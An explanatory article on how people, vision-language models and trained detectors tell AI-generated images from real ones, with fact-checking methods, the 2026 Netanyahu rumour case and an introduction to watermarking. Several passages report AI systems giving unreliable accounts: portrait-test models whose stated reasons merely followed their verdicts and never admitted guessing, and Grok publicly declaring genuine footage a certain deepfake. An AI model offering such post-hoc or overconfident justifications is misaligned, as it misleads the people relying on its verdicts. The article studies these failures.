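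The team also measured what a forger gains by choosing among results. It reran the requests behind 39 of its hand-picked fakes at least 11 times each and put all 482 new pictures online without sorting them. The hand-picked versions were harder to recognise than 84% of the unsorted ones. Among the most deceptive fakes, picking by hand accounted for 31 percentage points of the difference. Groh took some comfort from this in Kellogg Insight's *When Put to the Test, Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes?* (2025), saying "I don't see a deluge of photorealistic images happening in 2025." His reasoning holds only while people do the picking, and a machine checker could do it instead.

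### Does training help?

In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the performance of 32 US government intelligence analysts. Each analyst judged 40 pictures from the earlier experiment, attended a 30-minute talk and judged another 40. The speaker went through the five types of fault with 50 generated pictures and seven photographs. The speaker used the photographs, which had odd features caused by compression or poor focus, to teach the analysts that a flaw alone does not prove AI use.

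Before the talk, the analysts scored 72%, about as well as the public. Kamali and colleagues reported that the talk raised the analysts' accuracy by 9 percentage points, with a gain of 14 points on real photographs and no reliable gain on fakes. This would reverse the usual pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues had trained people to recognise faces made by generative adversarial networks. Those people became nearly 20 points better at recognising the fakes but 5 points worse at recognising genuine faces, because the training had partly just made them more suspicious.

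However, the 9 points do not measure the effect of the talk. The team had split the pictures into two halves. One group of analysts saw half A before the talk and half B afterwards, and the other group saw them in the opposite order. The team's published estimates imply these averages:

| | Before the talk | After the talk |
|---|---|---|
| Half A | 72% | 78% |
| Half B | 68% | 73% |

On the same pictures, analysts who had heard the talk did 6 points better on half A and 5 points better on half B. The figure of 9 is the difference between the two groups' gains, as one group went from 68% to 78% and the other from 72% to 73%. But both groups heard the same talk, so this difference mainly shows that half A was easier than half B.

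The same calculation gives a gain of about 3 points on real photographs and 8 points on generated pictures. This fits another of the team's own analyses, which found that analysts became better at telling the two apart and slightly more inclined to answer "AI". A gain mostly on real photographs would have made them more inclined to answer "real". The likelihood ratio of an analyst's flag rose from about 2.2 to 2.6. That is a modest gain from a half-hour talk, but the talk did not teach analysts to distrust genuine pictures, as Chen's training had. Nobody retested the analysts weeks later.

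How people are taught seems to matter. Bray and colleagues found in 2023 that a written list of things to look for, without pictures or feedback, produced no significant improvement. After the talk, the analysts more often named a specific fault in their comments, such as "chair seats don't levitate, usually".

All the generated pictures in both of Kamali's studies came from generators available in 2024, so any skill people showed or learned there was partly skill at spotting those generators' mistakes.

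### People and newer pictures

Tests with newer generators give very different results depending on the subject. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people between August 2025 and January 2026, using a pool of 70 photographs of faces and 140 AI versions of the same faces that they had made in July 2025 with ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. People averaged 85% accuracy, well above the score for portraits in the 2024 experiment, although the generators were newer. One likely reason is that Kamali's team had hand-picked its most convincing pictures. People may also have learned what AI portraits look like. Accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to about 66% among those in their sixties, and people on phones did worse than people at computers.

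People who said they had looked at texture scored about 4 points better than others of the same age and sex on the same kind of device. People who had looked for abnormal text did worse, as we would expect if people kept using a well-known giveaway after it stopped working.

Photographs of objects are harder to judge. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 real photographs of the kind that people submit in small legal disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and cracked screens. They had a language model describe each photograph, including its poor lighting and clumsy framing, and gave the descriptions to six image generators. The 136 volunteers were right 64.8% of the time when telling real from generated pictures. On pictures from the two best generators, Gemini 3 Pro Image and FLUX.2 Max, they scored 48.5% and 51.0%, no better than guessing.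 A cracked phone screen has no features like fingers that viewers can check for errors, and almost any pattern of cracks is possible.

### Machines judging portraits

*Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 vision-language models on 198 of the portraits from the Kim and Kim study. Each model saw four labelled examples, as the human volunteers had, and then judged one portrait at a time. The best of the 14 models tested in June 2026 only matched people in their twenties and thirties. Four weeks later the team tested five new releases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties.

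Accuracy alone doesn't show how differently the models behaved. The table gives hit rates and false-alarm rates for four of them and for people of all ages. It also gives the resulting likelihood ratios and the probability that a flag would justify if the starting probability were 20%.

| Checker | Fakes flagged | Genuine portraits flagged | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
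| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87% | 1.5% | about 58 | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 23% | 4.4 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 68% | 1.4 | 26% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 1.5% | about 12 | 75% |
| People aged 20–69 | 85% | 14% | 5.9 | 60% |

Claude Fable 5 caught every fake but also flagged nearly a quarter of the genuine portraits, so its flag was weaker evidence than a person's. Llama 4 Maverick was the least accurate of the 19 models and accepted almost every portrait as genuine, so its rare flags were stronger evidence. The ratios for GPT-5.6 Sol and Llama 4 Maverick are rough because each model flagged only one of the 66 genuine portraits. A second false alarm would have halved either model's ratio.

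People of every age made the two kinds of error about equally often. Only a few models did, and these did not include the two new leaders. A newsroom that knows a model leans toward one kind of error can partly correct for it, but the lean differed between models, even those from the same company.

The models' stated confidence was matching their accuracy more closely. A well-calibrated checker is right about 90% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%. Llama 4 Maverick's average stated confidence was 87.5%, but it was right only 58.3% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the two figures differed by 0.1 percentage points. It was also noticeably more confident when right than when wrong, unlike nearly all the June models.

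Kim and colleagues then ran every model five more times with different labelled examples. On average, a model changed its answer at least once on about one portrait in four. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 92.1% over these runs but fell to 84.5% in one of them. Some of this variation was random, since two of the OpenAI models from June changed about one answer in ten when given an identical request.

The scores may also be too high, because the answers could have been in a model's training data. The portraits had been on a public website since August 2025, and the published files showed which ones were real.

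The models did much worse on Tan's legal evidence. GPT-5.1, two Gemini 3 models and Qwen3-VL flagged none of the 200 real photographs, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the pictures from Gemini 3 Pro Image. A flag from one of these models would therefore be good evidence of a fake, but a pass would be almost no evidence that a picture is real. The four models tended to make the same mistakes, so using all four adds little to using one. People's mistakes were largely unrelated to the models', so a person is a more useful second check than another model.

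### The shortcut problem

A checker can give the right answer for the wrong reason. If every fake in a test has an impossible shadow and was made by the same program, a model can get full marks by recognising the texture that program leaves behind, without checking the shadows. It would then fail on fakes from another program, and it would flag a genuine photograph that somebody had cleaned up with the first one. A model can also call a picture fake because its subject is unlikely, as may have happened with the pope and the rainbow flag. File formats and picture shapes can serve as shortcuts too if they differ between the real and fake pictures in a test.

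In *When Eyes Betray AI*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent such shortcuts while training a detector to notice impossible gazes. They took photographs of two people looking at each other and had a generator repaint only a band around the eyes, which often left the pair looking slightly past each other. Each fake had the same people, lighting and background as its original, so the detector could not use those to tell them apart. On new pictures made the same way, the detector's score rose from 86% to 99.9% after retraining.

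On 198 ordinary pictures of people interacting, some real and some wholly generated, the score rose only from 67.8% to 71.5%. The detector caught 151 of the 165 fakes, up from 134, but it also wrongly flagged 16 of the 33 genuine photographs, up from 15. The likelihood ratio barely rose, from 1.8 to 1.9. In the training pairs, all of the fakes and none of the genuine pictures had repainted eyes, so a detector could reach 99.9% by recognising the repainting, without working out where anyone was looking. When the team asked general-purpose models to use gaze to explain why pictures were fake, the models still wrote about texture.

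Zeng and colleagues' tests of image and claim have a similar weakness. On news photographs in which a generator had changed one detail to clash with the claim, general models scored between 39% and 64%, where guessing would give about 50%. The checker the team trained for the task scored 95%, and 90% on kinds of alterations it had not seen in training. But every mismatched picture had passed through an image generator, and every matching one was an untouched photograph. Although the checker did use the claim, some of its accuracy could still come from traces of the editing. Testing it on edited pictures that fit their claims would show how much.

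### A test that changes the method

In October 2026, Esfahani, Salem and colleagues built a test that directly exposes vision models' use of shortcuts (*Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*). They used 3D graphics software to render 500 simple scenes, each in one correct version and ten faulty ones. The faults included missing shadows, wrong reflections and objects floating above a table.

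The software could produce the same fault in more than one way. For example, the team could make a shadow fall in the wrong direction by moving the light or by pasting in a shadow from another rendering. They trained a model on faults made by only one method. If it had learned how shadows work, it should also detect faults made by the other.

The team trained LLaVA-1.5, a small vision-language model, to name the fault in each picture. Its score, averaged over the ten faults and the correct version, was 64.0% on new scenes. The score fell to 52.4% with unfamiliar objects and lighting, and to 40.8% with an unfamiliar method of making the fault. A good part of the original score had therefore come from traces of the method. But 40.8% is still far better than guessing among eleven labels, so the model had presumably learned something about the faults themselves. Human volunteers scored 82% on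 the standard scenes.

Before this training, LLaVA-1.5 called 97% of the faulty pictures and 98% of the correct ones faulty. LLaVA-1.5 is far weaker than the models in the portrait test, and larger models might lose less accuracy when the method changes. The design could be applied to any of them.

### Modern objects in old photographs

*AnachroBench* (Park, Lim and colleagues, November 2026) is the best test so far of whether models can use contradictions with known facts to detect AI-made images. The researchers collected photographs taken between 1870 and 1929 in eight countries and used Google's image generator to insert one object into each, such as a drone or a golf cart, from a list of 45 that people did not use before 1930. Human reviewers rejected any picture in which the object was badly placed, the wrong size or visibly pasted in. This left 1,600 pairs of original and altered photographs.

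For each picture, a model had to say whether it showed the object and whether the scene was consistent with a given country and period. The second question didn't mention the object. The two answers distinguish models that fail to detect an object, such as a drone, from models that detect it but still judge the scene consistent.

Many models detected the anachronistic object but did not classify the picture as inconsistent with its period. Llama 3.2 found the objects more reliably than almost any other model, but it classified only 23% of the pictures in which it had found one as inconsistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 92%, and three human volunteers averaged 89%.

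Park's team then checked whether a model might be rejecting any picture that shows signs of editing. It used the same process to insert objects that did exist at the time into 572 photographs. A model that reacts to editing would reject these too.

| Model | Rejected the picture after seeing a modern object | Rejected the picture after seeing a period object | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
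| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.2% | 6.5% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.1% | 3.9% | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 15.7% | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 0.4% | about 180 |

The large gaps between the two middle columns are good evidence that these models were judging the object, not the editing. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro also stayed ahead when the team rebuilt part of the test with an OpenAI image generator.

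Success depended heavily on the object. All four models in the table did poorly with Frisbees. On average, the 18 models tested saw traffic cones easily but recognised them as out of place only 20% of the time, compared with 60% for helicopters. People know there were no helicopters in 1890, but few could say when traffic cones appeared.

The models could often have done better with what they knew. The team picked 84 difficult pictures and asked six models to explain their answers. All six had found the object when asked about it directly, yet they mentioned it in only 8.5% of their wrong answers, compared with 94% of their correct ones. Asking a model to list and date the objects in a picture would presumably work better than asking whether the scene looks right.

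All 18 models were at least a year old at publication, so current models may do better. The inserted objects are also easier to notice than many real anachronisms. Clothing was the most common kind in *Synthetic History*, and a collar from the wrong decade is much harder to spot than a drone.

### Reasons that follow the verdict

Many explanations from machine checkers are unreliable, so a person may not be able to get round the shortcut problem by checking them. In the portrait test, the models wrote 3,738 one-sentence reasons, and nearly half mentioned overly smooth skin. Models that gave this reason were right 24 points more often than average on AI portraits, but 78 points less often on genuine ones. The reason mainly reflected the model's answer. Models that answered "AI" called the skin too smooth, and those that answered "real" called the face natural, whatever the portrait looked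 like.

The models also never admitted to guessing. About half of the human volunteers said that they had relied partly on a feeling.

In *Defake-o3*, Deng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) prepared training data by telling Google's Gemini 3 Pro which pictures were fake and asking it to point out the faults. Some of the faults it described were not there, and it called some normal hands and correctly spelled words defective. People made the same mistake with the Monet that somebody had labelled as AI-made. Deng's team had three people check each fault Gemini claimed. They rejected claims that did not match the picture and claims such as "smooth skin", which retouched photographs can show too. The team used these decisions to train a checker that zooms in on suspicious areas and marks where each fault is.

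That design makes an explanation useful, because an editor can look at the marked spot and see whether the guitar string really ends in mid-air. The design cannot guarantee that this fault led the model to its verdict. That matters less in a newsroom, because if the string does end in mid-air, the editor has evidence regardless of how the model found it.

### Detectors that ignore what a picture shows

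Some researchers draw the opposite lesson from shortcuts and want detectors to ignore content entirely. In *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors*, Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues (2026) train detectors on the faint noise that remains after removing the visible picture. They also cut pictures into small patches and shuffle and rotate them, so the scene no longer makes sense. They argue that an attacker can easily change what a picture shows, and that a detector that has learned particular kinds of scene will fail on others.

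A detector of this kind cannot be misled by an unlikely subject, but it would pass a real photograph of Paris captioned as London. It also relies only on statistical traces, which weaken when people share pictures online. In 2023 Corvi and colleagues found that cropping and compression left four trained detectors little better than guessing.

### What laboratory tests leave out

In most of these tests, about half or more of the pictures are fake, which is true of few real collections. If the pictures reaching a newsroom resembled the portraits in the 2026 test but only 1% were fake, about 37% of those that GPT-5.6 Sol flagged would be fake, compared with about 6% of those that an average person flagged. People who take such a test also know that some of the pictures are fake, while somebody scrolling through a news feed has no such warning. In the 2024 experiment, visitors began by calling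 63% of the images fake and became less suspicious after seeing a few more.

The test files are also usually clean. Volunteers and models see a picture at the size the researchers chose, whereas a fact-checker may get a screenshot of a compressed copy, which can lower the hit rate and raise the false-alarm rate.

An average score also depends on which generators the researchers include, and forgers are free to use the best ones. Tan's volunteers would have scored close to 50% if the test had used only the two best generators, and much better than 64.8% if it had left them out.

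None of the tests included an opponent who adapts. Kamali's team came closest when it chose its most deceptive pictures by eye, and even that simple step made a large difference.

Finally, the people and models in these tests could not check outside sources such as maps, earlier uploads or witnesses, so their scores mostly reflect what somebody can learn from the picture alone. After a small earthquake in England in December 2025, an AI-generated image on social media showed a railway bridge in Lancaster badly damaged. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped the trains and sent people to inspect the bridge, delaying 32 services.

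## What happens in real fact-checking

Network Rail could send people to look at the bridge in Lancaster, but most fact-checkers are far from the scene, so they compare a picture with maps, satellite images and other people's footage of the same place and time.

### Checking a place

A checker usually starts with the location given in the caption. The checker opens a map of that place and picks out details in the picture that would be hard to move, such as a hill, a bend in the road or the number of windows on a wall. The checker then looks for the same details, in the same relative positions, in satellite images or street-level photographs. One match proves little, but several together can be strong evidence. Suppose one street corner in 100 has a church, one in 50 has a tram stop and one in 20 has a road that forks. If these features are independent, only one corner in 100,000 has all three.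 A mismatch counts against the caption only if the feature could not have changed since the date of the reference picture.

Sarah Thompson of the American fact-checking site Lead Stories used this method in the first week of the 2026 war between Iran and the US and Israel. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had announced on 28 February that they had destroyed an American early-warning radar in Qatar, and on 3 March an X account posted a picture of a wrecked radar. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, found the real site on Google Maps and compared it with a drawing that the US Air Force had published in 2017, before construction. The real radar has three circular antenna arrays, but the picture showed a single octagonal one. Bomb damage could not explain that difference, so the picture could not show that radar.

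### Checking a date

Shadows can test a date because the height of the sun depends on the place, the day and the hour. The sun's angle above the horizon, h, follows from

sin h = sin φ × sin δ + cos φ × cos δ × cos H

where φ is the latitude of the place and δ is the latitude at which the sun passes directly overhead on that day. H is 15° for each hour before or after the moment when the sun is highest. On flat ground, the length of an upright object's shadow is its height divided by tan h.

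If somebody posts genuine footage of a mid-February march in London as the march of 16 May, the shadows can expose the false date. At London's latitude of 51.5° north, the midday sun reaches 57.5° on 16 May, when its declination (δ) is about 19°, and a person 1.8 metres tall casts a shadow of about 1.1 metres. In mid-February δ is about −13°, the sun reaches only 25.5°, and the same person's shadow is 3.8 metres long. Long midday shadows would rule out the May date. Comparing the direction of the shadows with the direction of the street on a map also gives the hour.

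Shadows alone can't always establish an image's date. The midday sun is as high in late October as in mid-February, and its height on a given date is the same every year. Cloudy days produce no sharp shadows, and a forger can calculate the right shadows for a false date. Weather records help to narrow the date, but a shower can wet one street and miss the nearest weather station.

A reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, can disprove a date without any measurement. In March 2026 an X account posted a picture of Dubai's Burj Khalifa tower, supposedly on fire. Summers (2026), in *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*, traced it to a 2015 newspaper article about fog. The search works on generated pictures too. In October 2026 people shared an image of a man in midair, supposedly thrown from a roller coaster in Georgia, and Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026)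 traced it to an AI-generated reel from 2025 about invented theme park disasters. If the search finds nothing, the checker learns little, because a new photograph has no earlier copies either.

Other footage of the same event is often the best evidence. Summers traced a video said to show "millions" at the funeral of Iran's supreme leader to a funeral in Beirut a year earlier by matching the procession to a news report. Lebanese flags were also visible on the truck. When X users passed off footage of a fire in Glasgow as an Iranian strike on Tel Aviv, Full Fact matched the clip to a video that the BBC had also used (*Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv*).

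### A radar in the wrong country

The Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted a more elaborate fake of the same supposed strike on the Qatar radar. It shared two satellite images on X as views of the radar before and after an Iranian drone destroyed it, and the post drew more than 950,000 views. DW's *Fact check* (2026) found that the site shown was a US naval base in Manama, the capital of Bahrain. The "before" image matched a Google Earth image dated 10 February 2025, including the positions of the vehicles.

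That match disproved the caption but left open whether the damage was real. Here the two images contradicted each other. According to DW, buildings changed shape between them, and Summers noticed extra buildings at the top and bottom of the "after" image. Arab News' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* reports that a row of cars was parked in identical positions in the Google Earth image and the altered one. A real satellite image taken after the attack, more than a year later, would be very unlikely to show the same cars in the same places. Google's detection tool also found its SynthID watermark in the "after" image.

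A fact-checker who asked only whether Iran had struck a US base in the Gulf could have passed this fake, because Iran really had attacked the base in Bahrain. Genuine satellite images showed damage there, though it differed in detail from the damage in the fake. Missiles had also reportedly hit a US base in Qatar.

Satellite checks also depend on access to trustworthy images. DW reports that many commercial providers restricted high-resolution images during the war to prevent their use for targeting. Then, on 30 July, Google added an image generator to Google Earth, the tool van Ess used to make his image of a nonexistent reactor. According to NPR's *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (2026), its reporters easily made pictures of fires on Iran's Kharg Island and of a flooded US Capitol. Google withdrew the feature the next day.

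One safeguard is to compare images from several map providers. Strick (2026), in *OSINT Field Notes #13*, describes a Russian military site near St Petersburg that was hidden on Yandex Maps under copied squares of fake forest. Other providers' images showed the buildings.

### Most misleading pictures are genuine

The largest count of misleading pictures comes from Community Notes, where volunteers on X write corrections to posts. A note appears under a post only after raters who usually disagree politically agree that it helps. *The Synthetic Media Shift*, from April 2026, covers 66,135 posts with images and 86,131 with videos that volunteers had written notes on. Keyword searches and the vision-language model Gemma 3 sorted the posts into three main groups.

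| Kind of misleading media | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine but miscaptioned | 60% | 76% |
| Edited | 23% | 9% |
| AI-generated | 16% | 13% |

The research team checked 600 of the labels by hand and agreed with 87% to 95% of them, depending on the group. A larger uncertainty is that the collection contains only posts that a volunteer had challenged, so it misses generated pictures that nobody suspected. Genuine pictures that volunteers wrongly called AI-made may also be in the wrong group. The AI share may be out of date too, since the data end in January 2026 and the number of AI-generated images rose from 1,524 in 2023 to 5,520 in 2025. Still, professional fact-checkers found something similar during the Iran war. Chopra (2026) reports in *What's real anymore?* that the news agency AFP had published more than 500 debunks by 1 April, and that between a fifth and a quarter of them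 involved AI.

The error in a miscaptioned photograph is in the caption, so the image itself shows no trace of it. An AI detector would be right to call the 2015 picture of the Burj Khalifa genuine, but a reader might take that as confirmation that the tower was on fire. A factual check compares the caption with what actually happened, so it works however the picture was made. Even a perfect AI detector would have caught only 16% of the misleading images in this collection.

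Real detectors were far from perfect. The team tested several on 10,866 of the AI-generated images and an equal number of miscaptioned images, which served as the genuine ones. The table gives the hit rates for fakes posted in the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2025. False-alarm rates stayed roughly level throughout, so the likelihood ratios use each detector's overall false-alarm rate.

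| System | Hit rate, early 2023 | Hit rate, late 2025 | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio, early 2023 → late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE (trained detector) | 75% | 39% | 31% | 2.4 → 1.3 |
| B-Free (trained detector) | 71% | 42% | 28% | 2.5 → 1.5 |
| Gemma 3 (vision-language model) | 82% | 62% | 31% | 2.7 → 2.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (vision-language model) | 61% | 46% | 21% | 2.9 → 2.2 |

By late 2025, a flag from RINE should have raised a 20% suspicion that an image was AI-generated to only about 24%. In a thousand misleading images with the mix above, RINE would flag about 64 of the AI-generated ones and about 184 of the miscaptioned ones. All of those posts would deserve a correction, but "this is AI" would be the wrong correction for about three in four.

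Gemma 3 helped label the images, though it had the note and the post to work from, so its scores may be too high. Some models may also have seen the older fakes in their training data, which would exaggerate the decline. None of these systems is among the best of late 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better on portraits, but nobody has published its score on this collection.

Volunteers took longer to add a first note to AI-generated images than to miscaptioned ones, with a median wait of 11.7 hours compared with 9.4. During the war, an X account posted an AI-generated video of the Burj Khalifa collapsing. Anyone in Dubai could have seen that the tower was still standing, but according to Chopra the video had 10 million views and no visible note after 20 hours.

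Once volunteers had written a note, they reached agreement on 36% of posts with AI-generated videos, compared with 30% of miscaptioned ones. *The Synthetic Media Shift* suggests that generated videos still contain visible faults that make them easy to judge. Another possible reason is that notes often link to a chatbot's verdict, which gives raters something to agree with. Grok, the chatbot built into X, accounted for nearly half of the mentions of AI systems in notes on images. Agreement doesn't guarantee that a note is correct, as the Netanyahu case shows.

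### What a crowd looks for

The Reddit forum r/RealOrAI gives a better view of how ordinary people reason about suspicious media, because its rules require anyone who calls a post AI-made to explain why. In some posts, the submitter already knows the answer and privately gives it to the forum's bot, which publishes it after 12 hours. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, Elmas (2026) compared the crowd's verdict with that answer for 285 posts.

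The crowd was right about 72% of the 285 posts. It caught 95 of the 119 fakes (80%) but also called 55 of the 166 genuine posts AI-made (33%). An "AI-made" verdict therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, no better than website visitors managed in the 2024 experiment. The posts were probably harder than average, since people submit them as a challenge. The answers also come only from the 37% of submitters who replied to the bot.

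Over the year, the forum became more suspicious but no more accurate. The odds that it would call a genuine post AI-made rose by about 16% a month, but it also seemed to catch more fakes, which roughly offset the added errors. Elmas could not say whether better generators, changing habits or a different mix of posts caused the trend.

Elmas also had AI models sort 10,745 comments by the kind of reason they gave. About 70% cited something visible or audible, such as a hand, a shadow or a voice. Only 3.9% came from people who had traced the item to its source, for example with a reverse image search. These people judged the item AI-made 32% of the time, compared with 53% across all comments. Tracing therefore often cleared genuine media, which looking for visible faults can seldom do.

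In February 2026 the bot began to write a short summary of the arguments under each post, and 20.6% of these summaries mentioned a traced source. Elmas sees the summaries as a filter that favours reliable evidence, since one good match can settle a whole discussion. But if each of six comments has a 3.9% chance of tracing the source, there is a 21% chance that at least one does, so part of the increase could come from summaries simply keeping such evidence whenever it came up. The two figures also come from different mixtures of posts. Nearly all the summaries came from posts whose submitters wanted help, while the 3.9% figure includes challenge posts, where a rule against giving away the answer discourages people from posting a source.

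### Six fingers

In March 2026, looking for visible faults misled people on a much larger scale. Rumours that an Iranian strike had killed the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had been spreading for several days when he gave a televised press conference on 12 March. Somebody posted a still in which his right hand seemed to have six fingers, and the post drew nearly five million views. People took the apparent extra finger as proof that the video was AI-made, and concluded from this that he was dead.

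The still came from a copy covered in several broadcasters' logos. Thompson's other *Fact Check* (2026) found the moment 34 seconds into the official recording, where a shadow briefly forms beside a crease in Netanyahu's palm. In the frames just before and after, he has five fingers. Tuquero's *No, Netanyahu didn’t have six fingers during his press conference* (2026) added that Netanyahu had talked with reporters by video link and that several news outlets had covered the event. Both checks appeared within about a day, but on 13 March Grok told X users that the hand clearly showed six fingers and called this a classic AI artefact.

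On 15 March Netanyahu posted a video of himself buying coffee at the Sataf cafe near Jerusalem and holding up his hands for the camera. Viewers quickly found new faults. According to NDTV (2026), Grok said it was "100 per cent sure" the video was a deepfake, partly on the grounds that a prime minister would not discuss a war in a public cafe. The next day Netanyahu posted a video of himself meeting people outdoors, and a Community Note labelled that fake too. A third video, with the US ambassador Mike Huckabee, followed on 17 March, and Grok described it as AI-generated satire.

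The table lists the main supposed errors, with the explanations given by Thompson, by Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *Netanyahu denies death rumours in social media clip*, and by Chowdhury (2026), in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*

| Supposed error | Video | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth finger | Press conference | A passing shadow on the palm |
| Receipt dated 2024 | Cafe | The date reads 2026 in a sharper copy |
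| Guards in face masks, as in the pandemic | Cafe | Netanyahu's bodyguards have worn masks before to hide their identity |
| Coffee that stays level, a pocket that jumps | Cafe | Heavy video compression |
| Coffee stains that disappear | Cafe | A cut between two shots |
| Ring that disappears | Outdoors | Almost certainly compression or dropped frames |

The external checks, of the receipt and the masks, failed as badly as the check of the finger. One person misread the blurred date on the receipt, and another did not know how the bodyguards dressed.

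Long videos also make such finds likely. Half an hour of footage at 25 frames a second contains 45,000 frames. If one frame in 10,000 showed something like an extra finger, and frames were independent, the chance of finding at least one would be 99%. Real frames are not independent, but thousands of people looking for an odd one will usually find it. A sixth finger is also weaker evidence than it was in 2023, because newer generators rarely draw one.

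Tal Hagin, a media verification analyst, told Chowdhury that a claim about an official government account needs much stronger proof than one about a random TikTok video. The first claim is less likely to be true before the checker looks at the evidence. If a checker thinks there is one chance in a thousand that a press conference with reporters is synthetic, a sign ten times as likely to appear in synthetic footage as in real footage raises that to only about 1%.

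Specialists examined the cafe video too. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, passed it to three independent teams, who tested the lip movements, facial motion, gaze and pixels. None found significant evidence of AI manipulation. Some tools flagged pixels around the coffee cup, which the teams attributed to the contrast between the cup and the jacket. They thought the phone's portrait mode explained the blurred background. Farid's company, GetReal Security, also found no sign of AI. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results, though they could read the year on the cafe's till as 2026.

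The detector Hive had rated the same video 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and people cited this as proof that Netanyahu was dead. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, think a filter or light edit that blurred the background caused the error. They also ran 15 genuine photographs connected with the war through five detectors. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 13% of the photographs, and one flagged 40%. Hive flagged none, so a detector that does well on clean news photographs can still fail on a slightly blurred video.

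Ordinary geolocation gave a clearer answer than any of these tools. Lubell and Elwelly (2026), in *Netanyahu posts video in response to Iran rumours that he is dead*, report that Reuters matched the interior to older pictures of the cafe and confirmed the date from photographs and videos the cafe had posted that day. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, matched ceiling beams and shelves to a video that a design studio had posted in September 2025. The cafe's posts are the strongest evidence, because a generator could have copied an old interior but could not have made the owners announce a visit. The evidence did little to quiet the rumour, and the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared more than 218,000 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March.

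### A fake with real errors

A video that spread on 11 March, the day before the press conference, showed a man who looked like Netanyahu lying on a mound of rubble. Tuquero found two signs that AI had made it. Two rescue workers merged into each other, and another vanished.

Like the sixth finger, the merging bodies were an internal inconsistency that viewers found by looking closely, but they were better evidence because the error was larger. Compression can hide a ring or turn a shadow into a finger, since each takes up only a few pixels, but it does not remove a whole person from the middle of a scene. The obvious test is to check a sharper copy. The sixth finger and the date of 2024 both disappeared in better footage, but merging bodies should remain in any copy if the generator drew them that way.

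Outside evidence also gave checkers good reason to reject the video, even if they had missed the vanishing worker. No credible news organisation reported that Netanyahu had been injured, and he appeared before reporters the next day without visible injuries.

### Asking a chatbot

Grok's answers in March were part of a pattern. From February 2026, Full Fact asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models neutral questions about the claims it was checking, and it recorded 39 major errors in five months. Some answers described fakes as real, including a generated image of a funeral for Iranian children, and one Gemini model called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated. Several models gave correct answers after Full Fact published its article, which suggests they were repeating what they found online.

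Full Fact did not say how many questions it asked, so the 39 errors do not give an error rate. Google objected that the test used outdated models through a developer channel, and said that its public Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI pointed out that the questions contained links to social media posts, not the pictures. These objections may explain some of the errors, but they do not apply to Grok's statements about Netanyahu, which it made publicly to X users.

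### Fabricating a real place

Sam Gregory, the executive director of WITNESS, told Chowdhury that current AI still could not convincingly fabricate just any scenario in a real location "with full consistency", a limit that checks against maps rely on.

The limit is weaker for a forger who starts from a real picture. In July, anlen and Gregory (2026) pointed out in *Google Earth AI Fiasco Underscores Why Tech Firms Must Listen* that the fake of the Bahrain base kept the real geography. Companies are also deliberately making it easier to generate pictures from real scenes. Google offered businesses a tool that does this with Street View, giving the example of a spaceship hovering in front of the Washington Square Arch in New York. By August, Google (2026) had extended it to images and videos in its Flow app. In May, The Decoder's *Google pairs its Genie world model with Street View* (2026)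 still noted flaws such as soft textures in worlds that Google's Genie model generated from Street View pictures.

A fake made from a real image of a place also copies details from the day the image was taken. The Bahrain fake had the right buildings because they came from Google Earth, but it also had the cars that were there in February 2025. Street View images likewise preserve old posters, roadworks and trees in leaf. A fact-checker can search the same public archive for the original and compare the two. Every detail that should have changed but did not is evidence of a fake.

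That advantage disappears if the forger uses a fresh photograph. If someone photographs a street in the morning and has a generator add a fire, the buildings, shadows, weather and parked cars will be right. To expose that picture, a checker would probably need a witness or footage from another camera.

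## How watermarks and provenance records compare

A watermark could expose that picture of a burning street even if every building, shadow and parked car in it were right. A provenance record could help show that a photograph of a real fire came from a camera. Both methods depend on companies taking part, whereas anyone with a map can check whether a picture contradicts it.

### How a generator adds a watermark

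In a typical design for image watermarks, developers train two neural networks together. The first hides a string of bits, say 100 zeros and ones, in a picture by adjusting the pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. The second tries to read the bits back. During training, the developers compress, crop and resize the pictures before the second network reads them, so the first has to spread the bits so that they survive ordinary handling. Watermarks for video and sound work similarly. Google's SynthID puts its signal into the frames of a video or the waveform of a recording, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026).

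To check a picture, the detector reads 100 bits and counts how many match the generator's string. An unmarked picture contains no string, so each bit is like a coin toss and about 50 will match by chance. The probability that k or more match is

P(k or more) = [C(100, k) + C(100, k+1) + … + C(100, 100)] / 2¹⁰⁰

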